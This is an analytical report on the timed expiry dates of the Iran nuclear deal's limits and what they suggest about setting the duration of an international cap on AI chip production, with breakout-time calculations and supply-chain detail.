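# Sunset clauses in the Iran nuclear deal and the duration of a cap on AI chip fabrication

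## Background: limits on enrichment and limits on chip production

In July 2015, Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), often called the Iran nuclear deal, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and close inspection of its nuclear sites. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions that had badly hurt Iran's economy. The main limits were to lapse after 8, 10 and 15 years under sunset clauses, which end a limit on a set date unless someone acts to prolong it. Critics said from the start that the dates gave Iran permission to expand later. Defenders replied that Iran would have accepted no limits without end dates.

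The same argument now arises over artificial intelligence. Some researchers who think that advanced AI could kill everyone want governments to agree on a fab cap, a yearly limit on the number of AI chips, or the amount of AI computing power, that the world's chip factories may produce. Anyone drafting such a cap has to decide how long it lasts. It could end on a set date, as the Iranian limits did, lapse unless the parties renew it, or stay until researchers have worked out how to make advanced AI safe.

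### Enrichment, and what Iran traded

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis with a slightly higher share of uranium-235 than the gas that went in. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, in which each stage feeds the next.

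The same machines can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. An operator who has enriched uranium to 4 percent can feed it back in to enrich it further, perhaps after some changes to the piping, and most of the work is already done. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent, the highest level that the JCPOA allowed, the machines must remove about 810 of the other atoms. To go from there to 90 percent, they must remove only about 180 more.

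Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). For P kilograms of product, W of waste and F of feed, with uranium-235 fractions p, w and f, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

By this formula, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193 SWU if the operator starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. Reaching 3.67 percent takes 73 percent of that work, and reaching 20 percent takes 92 percent of it.

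Breakout time is the time a party would need, once it stops complying, to reach the dangerous result. For Iran, that meant enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. The deal left Iran with 5,060 enriching centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, each of which does a little under 1 SWU a year, so they would have needed about 14 months. The small stock of low-enriched uranium that Iran could keep would have cut that to about a year. American officials also estimated about a year under the deal, compared with two or three months before it.

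The arithmetic also explains why the JCPOA limited the number and power of Iran's centrifuges, the amount of enriched uranium it held, and the level of enrichment. An increase in any of these shortens breakout time. The limit on power mattered because 5,060 centrifuges five times as powerful as an IR-1 would cut breakout time from a year to less than three months. Iran also agreed to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would produce little plutonium, the other bomb material, and to let the IAEA monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines as well as its enrichment plants. In return, Iran got relief from United Nations sanctions, European embargoes on its oil and banks, and American penalties on foreign firms that traded with it.

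### From wafer to AI chip

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer, one layer at a time, and other machines etch and fill the patterns. Workers then cut the finished wafer into pieces called dies. Each generation of this technology is called a process node. Newer nodes have smaller features, so they fit more computing into the same area of wafer.

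The logic chip in an AI chip does the calculating, but it would sit idle much of the time without fast access to data. AI chips therefore also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. In the last step, advanced packaging, manufacturers mount the logic chip and the memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base.

Very few firms can do any of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, identifies the main companies at each step. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging, with no rival of comparable scale. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce HBM. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest nodes require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*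 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that most AI chips are made on versions of a single TSMC node that probably only two or three plants support.

The main exception is China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), points out that American export controls bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at fabs abroad. China is therefore building up production at home, and a cap on only TSMC and its suppliers would not cover that production.

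This narrowness makes a production limit conceivable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, noted in an analysis of chip exports that different generations of AI chip compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. Inspectors who watched any one of those steps would therefore see most of the world's output. New capacity is also slow to build. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will hold back chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still think a large expansion plausible. A secret fab is much less likely than a secret centrifuge plant. Iran began building its enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow without telling the IAEA, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and too complex. They expect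 this to hold for some years.

### What a cap could count

A fab cap needs a unit, and there are three candidates: wafers, chips and computing power.

Wafers are the easiest to check because they pass through a known building in numbered batches. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that chipmakers log each batch in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping records. But a wafer cap limits only the area of silicon, so a manufacturer that moved to a newer node would get more computing power from the same number of wafers and stay within the cap. Inspectors would also have to distinguish wafers for AI chips from wafers for phone chips, which share some of the same production lines.

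Counting finished chips avoids the second difficulty, since large memory and specialised circuits make an AI chip easy to recognise. It does not solve the first, because a chip count treats weak and strong chips alike and so rewards designers for making each chip as powerful as they can. Current production is also uncertain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the world's yearly output at the equivalent of about 5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that began shipping in 2024. That estimate is based on 3.5 million chips sold and a guess that these were 60 percent of the total, which would give nearly 6 million. The paper also notes that the number keeps changing as new designs replace old ones.

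The third unit, computing power, matches the cap's purpose most closely. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs Scher and colleagues, describes an H100 in its *Summary* of their draft agreement as 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. CFR cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time, performs 60 percent as well as an H100. A million 910Cs would therefore count as a million under a cap on chips but as 600,000 under a cap on H100-equivalents.

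The weakness of this unit is that it depends on a formula someone has to choose. American export controls already use one, Total Processing Performance, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes. The formula multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. It includes length because a chip can usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score would otherwise depend on the manufacturer's choice of number format. The original rule of October 2022 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China. A later rule added a test for memory. Under a cap on computing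 power, designers would likewise work around the formula and regulators would have to revise it, because no single score captures everything that makes a chip useful for AI.

Limits on enrichment can likewise be set by number of machines or by capacity. Counting centrifuges is like counting chips, and measuring separative work units (SWU) is like measuring H100-equivalents. The JCPOA's negotiators addressed this by fixing both the number of centrifuges and the permitted model.

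### The clearest draft of a cap

No cap on AI chip production is in force anywhere. The clearest text for one is a paragraph in a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), slightly less than some leading models of 2025 had used. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the fab to such a facility, and production would stop wherever they could not do so.

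Under Article VI, paragraph 7, the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". These limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. They should also stop any party from building up enough capacity, or a large enough stock of chips, to leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence.

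This is the equivalent of breakout time, with a prohibited AI system in place of a bomb. The concern is about fabs as much as chips. Scher and colleagues observe that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, whereas a fab can make new ones for many years, so a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw. They also consider the drastic alternative of dismantling both the chips and the industry that makes them, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more because a violator would first have to rebuild a supply chain that others could see. They decide against it because they believe inspectors can keep track of chips and because the world would lose any benefits the chips could bring.

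The paragraph permits a cap without requiring one, and it gives no number. Because the council acts by unanimous consent, either government could block a cap. MIRI's own summary of Article VI doesn't mention the production limit, which suggests that its drafters see the limit as a reserve power, secondary to the monitoring.

Limiting production to the replacement of old chips doesn't settle the number either, because the replacement rate depends on how long chips last. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Replacing that stock takes about 4 million chips a year if a chip lasts five years, and nearly 7 million if it lasts three. The rough estimate of current output falls between the two, so the rule could require a cut in production or allow an increase. If the new chips are better than the ones they replace,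 the world's total computing power keeps growing even under a cap that permits only replacement.

Other proposals are no more specific. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, MIRI's and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Four of the eight set numerical thresholds, but only for training runs or computing clusters, not for fab output. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose national quotas but do not say how large they should be. Governments would adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles change, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs.

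Two figures from 2026 resemble a cap on AI chip fabrication, but neither is one. The first is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario, also known as Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would require chip factories to register and submit to inspection. If production of consumer hardware, such as phones and laptops, were heading for about twice its current level, the plan suggests tradable production permits, a redesign that makes the chips useless for training AI, or both. One commenter on the scenario's announcement preferred a version built on "heavy restrictions on compute supply" but gave no figure. The second figure is in Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026), which reported in March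 that American officials were considering that limit for each Chinese company. The limit would have restricted buyers, but not how many chips the fabs could make.

The politics are also at an early stage. In the July 2026 version of the MIRI paper, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

If governments ever set a numerical cap on chip production, it will start to become outdated immediately. Iran's engineers were already testing better centrifuges when the JCPOA's negotiators settled on 5,060 IR-1s, and chip designers and AI developers would keep improving their work under a cap unless the agreement stopped them too. Both cases therefore raise the question of what should happen to a limit over time when the technology it restrains keeps improving.

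## Which limits in the Iran deal expired, and when

The JCPOA's negotiators expected Iran's centrifuges to improve and gave almost every limit its own end date. The terms ran from 5 to 25 years, and a few duties had no end date. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal, reproduced its main text and added further restrictions. *Annex I* contains the detailed nuclear limits, and *Annex V* sets out the order of events. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, publishes both annexes. Another document, covering years 11 to 13, was confidential.

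### Two starting dates

The deal's terms began on different days. The deal took effect on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Security Council endorsed it. Sanctions relief began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had put its surplus centrifuges into storage and taken the other first steps. The nuclear limits in Annex I ran from Implementation Day unless the annex specified otherwise, while the Security Council's restrictions on arms, missiles and nuclear trade ran from Adoption Day.

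The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* puts the end of Resolution 2231 in January 2026, which is three months too late. The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day. The date mattered because the resolution contained snapback, which let one party restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. Snapback would therefore have lapsed three months before the cap on operating centrifuges and more than five years before the limits on enrichment level and stockpile. The resolution was to end on schedule only if nobody had restored the old sanctions first, and Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025.

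The table gives the schedule as the parties wrote it. By the time most of these dates arrived, the United States had left the deal and Iran was exceeding the limits.

| Limit | Figure | Duration | Clock started | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in heavy conventional arms | Security Council approval, case by case | 5 years, or Broader Conclusion if earlier | Adoption Day | 18 October 2020 |
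| Trade in missile technology | Security Council approval, case by case | 8 years, or Broader Conclusion if earlier | Adoption Day | 18 October 2023 |
| Manufacture of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges | None at first, then up to 200 of each a year without rotors | 8 years | Implementation Day | January 2024 |
| Tests of IR-6 and IR-8 cascades | About 20 machines at first, then up to 30 | 8.5 years | Implementation Day | July 2024 |
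| Imports of sensitive nuclear goods | Security Council approval, case by case | 10 years | Adoption Day | 18 October 2025 |
| Operating centrifuges | 5,060 IR-1s | 10 years | Implementation Day | 16 January 2026 |
| Enrichment technology | Gas centrifuges only | 10 years | Implementation Day | 16 January 2026 |
| Replacement of IR-1s | 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines, according to the leaked plan | Years 11 to 13 | Implementation Day | January 2029 |
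| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | Implementation Day | 16 January 2031 |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent | 15 years | Implementation Day | 16 January 2031 |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz only | 15 years | Implementation Day | 16 January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | Entire inventory | 20 years | Implementation Day | 16 January 2036 |
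| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | All production and imports | 25 years | Implementation Day | 16 January 2041 |
| Work on nuclear weapon design | Prohibited | Permanent | Implementation Day | None |

### Years 8 to 10

For eight years, Iran could test its two most advanced centrifuges, the IR-6 and IR-8, but not produce them in quantity. Annex I allowed tests with uranium in small cascades. Iran had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together through welded pipes, so that the tests left no enriched uranium. It also had to dismantle two larger test cascades, each with 164 of the older IR-2m or IR-4 machines.

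These restrictions began to loosen at the end of year 8, in January 2024. Iran could then make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors, the spinning tubes that do the separating, so the machines could not enrich uranium. The permission still helped Iran, because it could open and test its production lines before it was allowed to finish a machine. Six months later, Iran could begin testing cascades of up to 30 machines of each type.

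The cap of 5,060 operating IR-1 centrifuges lasted until 16 January 2026. To meet it, Iran had put more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges into monitored storage. Because the IR-1 breaks down often, Iran could replace failed machines from this store. It could make new ones only if the store fell to 500. Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed at the underground Fordow site, but Iran was not allowed to enrich uranium with them.

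Other restrictions also ended at year 10. Iran could then fit rotors to its new IR-6s and IR-8s, still at a rate of 200 of each a year. It could explore other ways to enrich uranium, such as using lasers. It could also build prototypes of new centrifuge designs without approval from the Joint Commission, the body in which Iran and the other parties oversaw the deal.

The main text described what would follow as a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial enrichment programme. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Parsing the Iran Deal* that it was unclear how anyone would assess or enforce a reasonable pace. The parties relied on the confidential document for the numbers.

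### The confidential plan for years 11 to 13

Annex I commits Iran to follow its own long-term enrichment plan. Iran would submit the plan to the IAEA, which would check it every year. The other governments approved it during the negotiations, and the Obama administration gave it to Congress, but nobody published it. The Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016, and The Christian Science Monitor ran its report as *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*. Soon afterwards the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that was often critical of the deal, quoted the document section by section in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

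Until then, many people outside government believed that Iran's total capacity would stay flat through year 13. The Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, a chapter of a 2015 guide, describes the supposed rule that Iran would have to retire IR-1s with the same total output whenever it started an advanced machine. Starting an IR-6 that did the work of seven IR-1s, for example, would mean retiring seven IR-1s. Under that rule, breakout time would have stayed above 12 months until January 2029. The association's later summary, *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, still describes the replacements as having equivalent capacity.

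Under the leaked plan, Iran's enrichment capacity would start year 11 at the output of 5,060 IR-1s and rise at a roughly constant rate until the end of year 13, when Iran would have between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines. Iran could have 3,500 if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. Between those values, the permitted number fell as output per machine rose. At 3.6 or 5 SWU per machine, the total would be about 12,500 SWU a year (3,500 × 3.6 = 12,600 and 2,500 × 5 = 12,500).

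The plan therefore has an equal-capacity rule, but it applies between advanced models. It holds total capacity at about two and a half times the output of the 5,060 IR-1s. Any IR-1s still running would have reduced the number of new machines, and the parties would have adjusted the numbers every eight months as they measured performance. The Institute for Science and International Security also found a gap in the formula, which never lowered the permitted number of machines below 2,500. If Iran had raised output to 6 SWU per machine, it could have had 15,000 SWU a year.

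The leaked version is the more credible of the two. The Arms Control Association's chapter predates the leak, a second diplomat confirmed that the Associated Press had the real document, and the institute quotes the document directly. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary who had helped negotiate the deal, did not dispute the numbers. He replied that the administration had been "focused on 10 years on the minimum one-year breakout time", according to the Christian Science Monitor.

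The start date is less clear. The Associated Press put it in January 2027, but counting from Implementation Day, year 11 began in January 2026, when the cap on IR-1s lapsed. The earlier date fits the deal better, since a January 2027 start would leave a year that neither the cap nor the plan covered.

From the middle of year 12, Iran could also test one full cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and one of up to 84 IR-8s. The plan ended after year 13, and Moniz confirmed that Iran could then install any number of advanced centrifuges, although the production limit of 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year seems to have run to year 15. According to the institute, Iran intended to build up quickly to 100,000 SWU a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that fueling Iran's power reactor at Bushehr would take about that much.

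Iran described the whole plan as a voluntary commitment. The institute worried that Iran might speed it up on its own, and could not see what the other parties could do about it under the deal.

### Year 15 and after

The limits that kept Iran's uranium far from weapons grade were all to end on 16 January 2031. Until then, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and only at Natanz. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin) or the equivalent in other forms. Most finished reactor fuel did not count towards the 300 kilograms.

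In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his testimony to the US Senate, the institute's president estimated that 5,000 IR-1s would produce about 100 kilograms of the gas every month (Albright, 2015). To stay under the stockpile limit, Iran would have to dilute or export that much each month, or stop its centrifuges.

Several bans were to lapse on the same day. They covered building new heavy-water reactors, producing uranium metal, which a bomb core requires, and reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. Iran added that it did not intend to start reprocessing afterwards either. Inspectors would also lose their right to visit Natanz daily, along with a special procedure that gave them access to suspect sites within 24 days.

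The IAEA was to keep tracking centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors, until 2036, and uranium ore concentrate until 2041. This monitoring makes a secret plant harder to supply, because its operators would need centrifuges and uranium that inspectors had never counted, but it doesn't restrict how much uranium Iran may enrich.

The permanent duties mostly concern weapons. Iran promised never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Annex I also permanently bans computer models of nuclear explosives and several kinds of equipment for detonating or testing them, though the Joint Commission could approve some of that equipment for other purposes. Iran also agreed to send all used fuel from the rebuilt Arak reactor abroad for as long as the reactor ran, and to tell the IAEA about new nuclear facilities as soon as it decided to build them.

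The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran was to apply it provisionally and seek its parliament's ratification after eight years. But Perkovich and colleagues noted that nothing explicitly required Iran to bring it into force, so it might not have been in force when the other limits ended.

### Transition Day and the Broader Conclusion

Transition Day, one step in the schedule, was to come eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA reported a Broader Conclusion. A Broader Conclusion is a finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency has to check declared activities and look for undeclared ones, which can take years.

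Under Annex V, the European Union would then end its remaining nuclear and missile sanctions. The US administration, which had waived many of its sanctions but not repealed them, would ask Congress to repeal them. Iran would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol.

Because of the words "whichever is earlier", the finding could bring relief forward but not delay it. If the IAEA had been satisfied in 2020, Transition Day would have come that year. Relief came due in October 2023 even if the IAEA still had doubts. If the wording had been "whichever is later", Iran would have had to satisfy the inspectors before getting relief.

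Resolution 2231 applied the same formula to the UN restrictions on arms and missiles. The IAEA never reached a Broader Conclusion, but the missile restrictions still lapsed on 18 October 2023. If the IAEA had reached one, nuclear imports would have required ten working days' notice instead of the Security Council's advance approval.

The finding had no effect on the limits in Annex I. The cap of 5,060 centrifuges, for example, would have lasted just as long whether the report was favourable or unfavourable. The Joint Commission could review how long the UN restrictions should last, but it could recommend a change only by consensus. Iran sat on the commission, so it could block any extension.

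### How much each expiry shortened breakout

The formula for separative work shows which of these dates mattered most. As before, the uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 SWU if Iran starts from natural uranium. The calculation also assumes that an IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, that the centrifuges run continuously and that Iran loses no time changing the piping between them.

Some of that work had already gone into producing Iran's permitted stockpile. The 300 kilograms of gas contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, and enriching it to 3.67 percent had taken 4.66 SWU per kilogram, or about 940 SWU. That left 4,460 SWU for breakout. The 5,060 IR-1s could supply about 4,550 SWU a year, so breakout would take 357 days.

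The Institute for Science and International Security put the output of an IR-2m in a production cascade at 3.7 SWU a year and estimated 6.5 for an IR-6. With everything else unchanged, replacing the IR-1s with 5,060 IR-2ms would cut the breakout time to 87 days, and replacing them with the same number of IR-6s would cut it to 49. The leaked plan allowed fewer machines, with a total output of 12,500 SWU a year, which gives a breakout time of 130 days.

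The next case keeps the same IR-1s and changes only the stockpile. About 1,250 kilograms of gas at 3.67 percent is enough to make one bomb without any other uranium, if the operator strips the waste down to the enrichment level of natural uranium. The remaining enrichment takes about 1,470 SWU, or 118 days with the IR-1s. If Iran could also enrich to 20 percent, about 190 kilograms of gas would be enough, well under the old weight limit, and the remaining enrichment would take only about 440 SWU, or 35 days.

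The table gives breakout time in days for combinations of these changes.

| Enrichment capacity | 300 kg at 3.67 percent | 1,250 kg at 3.67 percent | 190 kg at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s (4,550 SWU a year) | 357 | 118 | 35 |
| Leaked plan, end of year 13 (12,500) | 130 | 43 | 13 |
| 5,060 IR-2ms (18,700) | 87 | 29 | 9 |
| 5,060 IR-6s (32,900) | 49 | 16 | 5 |
| Iran's long-term aim (100,000) | 16 | 5 | 2 |

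Lifting the limit on enrichment level makes the largest single reduction, cutting breakout time to a tenth. Lifting only the limit on the amount of 3.67 percent uranium cuts it to a third, a slightly larger reduction than the centrifuge replacements in the leaked plan make. A larger stockpile would shorten it a little further, because an operator with uranium to spare can discard waste that contains more uranium-235. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Timetable* (2020) estimates a breakout time of at least 2.3 months for 6,104 IR-1s with ample reactor-grade uranium. The gain from a larger stockpile soon levels off, but each additional centrifuge shortens breakout time further.

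Each of these changes would take effect some time after a limit lapsed. A larger or richer stockpile lets Iran do more of the work that a bomb requires beforehand, without breaking the deal, though the total work stays the same. Going from the permitted stockpile to 190 kilograms at 20 percent takes about 4,000 SWU, which is nearly 11 months of work for the IR-1s but less than four months at 12,500 SWU a year. The order of the dates therefore favoured Iran, which could install faster machines from year 11, then use them to build up a stockpile quickly once year 15 had passed.

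For the first ten years, the calculated 357 days agrees with the official estimate of about a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), that time would have begun to shrink once limits started to expire in January 2026. The main dispute about this period was over the centrifuges Iran had in storage. If Iran had reinstalled its roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, the time would have been six and a half months by the same calculation, close to the seven months that the Institute for Science and International Security calculated.

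The institute estimated a breakout time of four months at the end of year 13, compared with 130 days in this report, or 112 if the IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades are included. The Associated Press calculated six months or less. Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, objected that breakout time would not be halved by year 11. He could be right under the plan, because a steady increase in capacity gives about seven months at the end of year 11 and five and a half months a year later. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* says the plan would reduce breakout time to a few weeks or less. With the stockpile limit still in force, three weeks would require about 77,000 SWU a year, six times what the plan allowed by year 13, so the foundation's figure can only apply to a later date.

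An unnamed diplomat quoted in The Forward's *Secret add-on to Iran deal may allow stepped-up nuclear production by 2027* credited the stockpile limit with making the decline in breakout time gradual. The table supports this. At the capacity planned for year 13, breakout takes 130 days with the limit and 43 days with a stockpile large enough for one bomb.

Estimates for year 15 vary more because they depend on how many machines Iran could install after January 2029, when the plan no longer specified a number. In *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, some contributors expect two to three months and others a few weeks. Two to three months would require roughly 18,000 to 27,000 SWU a year. A few weeks would require close to the 100,000 that Iran wanted, which would have been hard to reach in two years with centrifuges that had never run at scale.

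All these figures assume that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant. It also reports that one of these officials described breakout time as a useful measure for negotiating the deal and winning support for it. A former White House official said the one-year target was meant to give other governments time to respond.

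After January 2031, the limits on uranium stockpile and enrichment level would no longer have slowed Iran's progress toward a bomb. Albright told the Senate that breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, could then shrink to days. President Obama had said much the same about years 13 to 15 of the deal. If Iran had an enrichment capacity of 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year and enough reactor-grade uranium to enrich further for one bomb, breakout would take five days.

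## The view that the expiry dates legitimized later expansion

Many critics of the JCPOA feared that Iran would cheat, but their objection to the expiry dates applied even if it complied. If Iran waited until 2031, it could have a huge enrichment industry and a breakout time of days without breaking the deal.

Critics usually made four claims together. The legal claim was that an industrial-scale programme would become lawful after the last expiry date. The technical claim was that the research Iran could do in the meantime would leave it ready to expand on that date. The strategic claim was that Iran would gain more by waiting than by cheating. The bargaining claim was that the other governments gave up their sanctions early and could not rebuild the pressure later.

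### The critics' case

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, addressed the US Congress on 3 March 2015, during the negotiations. In the speech, which appears in USIP's *Netanyahu Speech* (2015), he argued that Iran might get a bomb by violating the deal, but that the greater danger was Iran getting one "by keeping the deal". He said that nearly all the limits would end in about a decade, which he called a blink of an eye in the life of a nation, and that Iran could then be weeks from having the material for an entire arsenal, "with full international legitimacy".

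Netanyahu said that Iran planned to have 190,000 centrifuges, but he seems to have confused centrifuges with separative work units (SWU), which measure enrichment work. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, cite a letter of October 2015 in which Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, asked for a plan to reach 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. About 29,000 IR-6 centrifuges could provide that capacity. The error barely weakens Netanyahu's argument, because with 190,000 SWU a year and a large stock of reactor-grade uranium, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb every three days.

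In April 2015, after the parties announced the outline of a deal, the former US secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz made the broader objection in the Wall Street Journal that Iran would get permanent relief from sanctions in exchange for temporary restraint. Iran had about 100 centrifuges when the negotiations began 12 years earlier and almost 20,000 by 2015, so in their view it had gradually turned the talks to its advantage. They expected Iran's neighbours to want an equivalent capability, and wrote that Saudi Arabia had already signalled as much.

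Mark Dubowitz, who leads the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the dates a "patient path" to a bomb. In his 2015 Senate testimony, *The Implications of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement*, he argued that just by complying with the deal, Iran could become a threshold nuclear power, able to build a bomb quickly whenever it chose.

When Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, he gave the sunset clauses as one of his reasons. He said that even if Iran fully complied, it could soon be on the verge of a nuclear breakout. At a later U.S. House hearing, a supporter of the withdrawal quoted Trump's description of the deal as among the "most one-sided transactions" the country had ever entered into. The speaker complained that Iran had received billions of dollars up front for limits that ended after 10 or 15 years.

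### Whether expiry amounts to permission

The legal claim relies mainly on one sentence in paragraph iv of the deal's main text, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015). (E3/EU+3 is the text's name for the six governments that negotiated with Iran, together with the EU's foreign policy chief.) In that sentence, the parties promise that if Iran successfully implements the deal, they will treat its programme "in the same manner as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state" in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All but five of the NPT's members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so Iran would have none either after implementing the deal.

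Under another paragraph, Iran starts phasing out its IR-1 centrifuges after ten years. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, a section-by-section analysis from another Washington think tank, says this seems to both allow and endorse a move to much faster machines.

Defenders of the deal can reply that it created no new permission. A speaker quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2015) argued that the NPT offers no basis for permanent limits on enrichment, and that none of the earlier UN resolutions on Iran had mentioned any. Those resolutions, from 2006 onwards, required Iran to suspend enrichment while it rebuilt international confidence. On this reading, a sunset clause only returns a country to the ordinary rules once it has rebuilt that confidence.

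But the earlier demand had no end date. Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Senate in June 2015 that, under the old American position, Iran could expand only after the IAEA had certified its record and the Security Council had voted to restore its normal standing (Takeyh 2015, *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Iran*). The United States could have vetoed that decision. The JCPOA replaced this condition with a date, so Iran no longer had to convince anyone before it expanded.

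Permission by expiry also differs from the mere absence of a ban because the other governments had agreed to the expiry dates. If they objected to a large Iranian programme in 2031, they would be objecting to something they had accepted, and would find it harder to persuade others to join new sanctions. People also draw conclusions from the end of a rule that they would not draw if the rule had never existed. FDD Action (2026) similarly warned that letting an American law, the Iran Sanctions Act, expire as scheduled on 31 December 2026 would signal to companies that the legal basis for sanctions was eroding.

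Still, the parties did not fully approve Iran's later expansion. They agreed that its programme should grow in line with economic considerations and international non-proliferation norms. Albright, who told the Senate that he was neutral on whether to support the deal, wanted Congress to use that wording. He proposed a declaration that the deal did not endorse semi-commercial enrichment and that enriching uranium above 5 percent at any date would contradict the deal's intent. He argued that Iran would have no economic reason to do either, and that an early objection would make later opposition easier.

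Takeyh points out that the United States worked aggressively to stop South Korea and Taiwan, both friendly governments, from acquiring enrichment or reprocessing capabilities. It could put the same pressure on Iran without violating the equal treatment required by paragraph iv.

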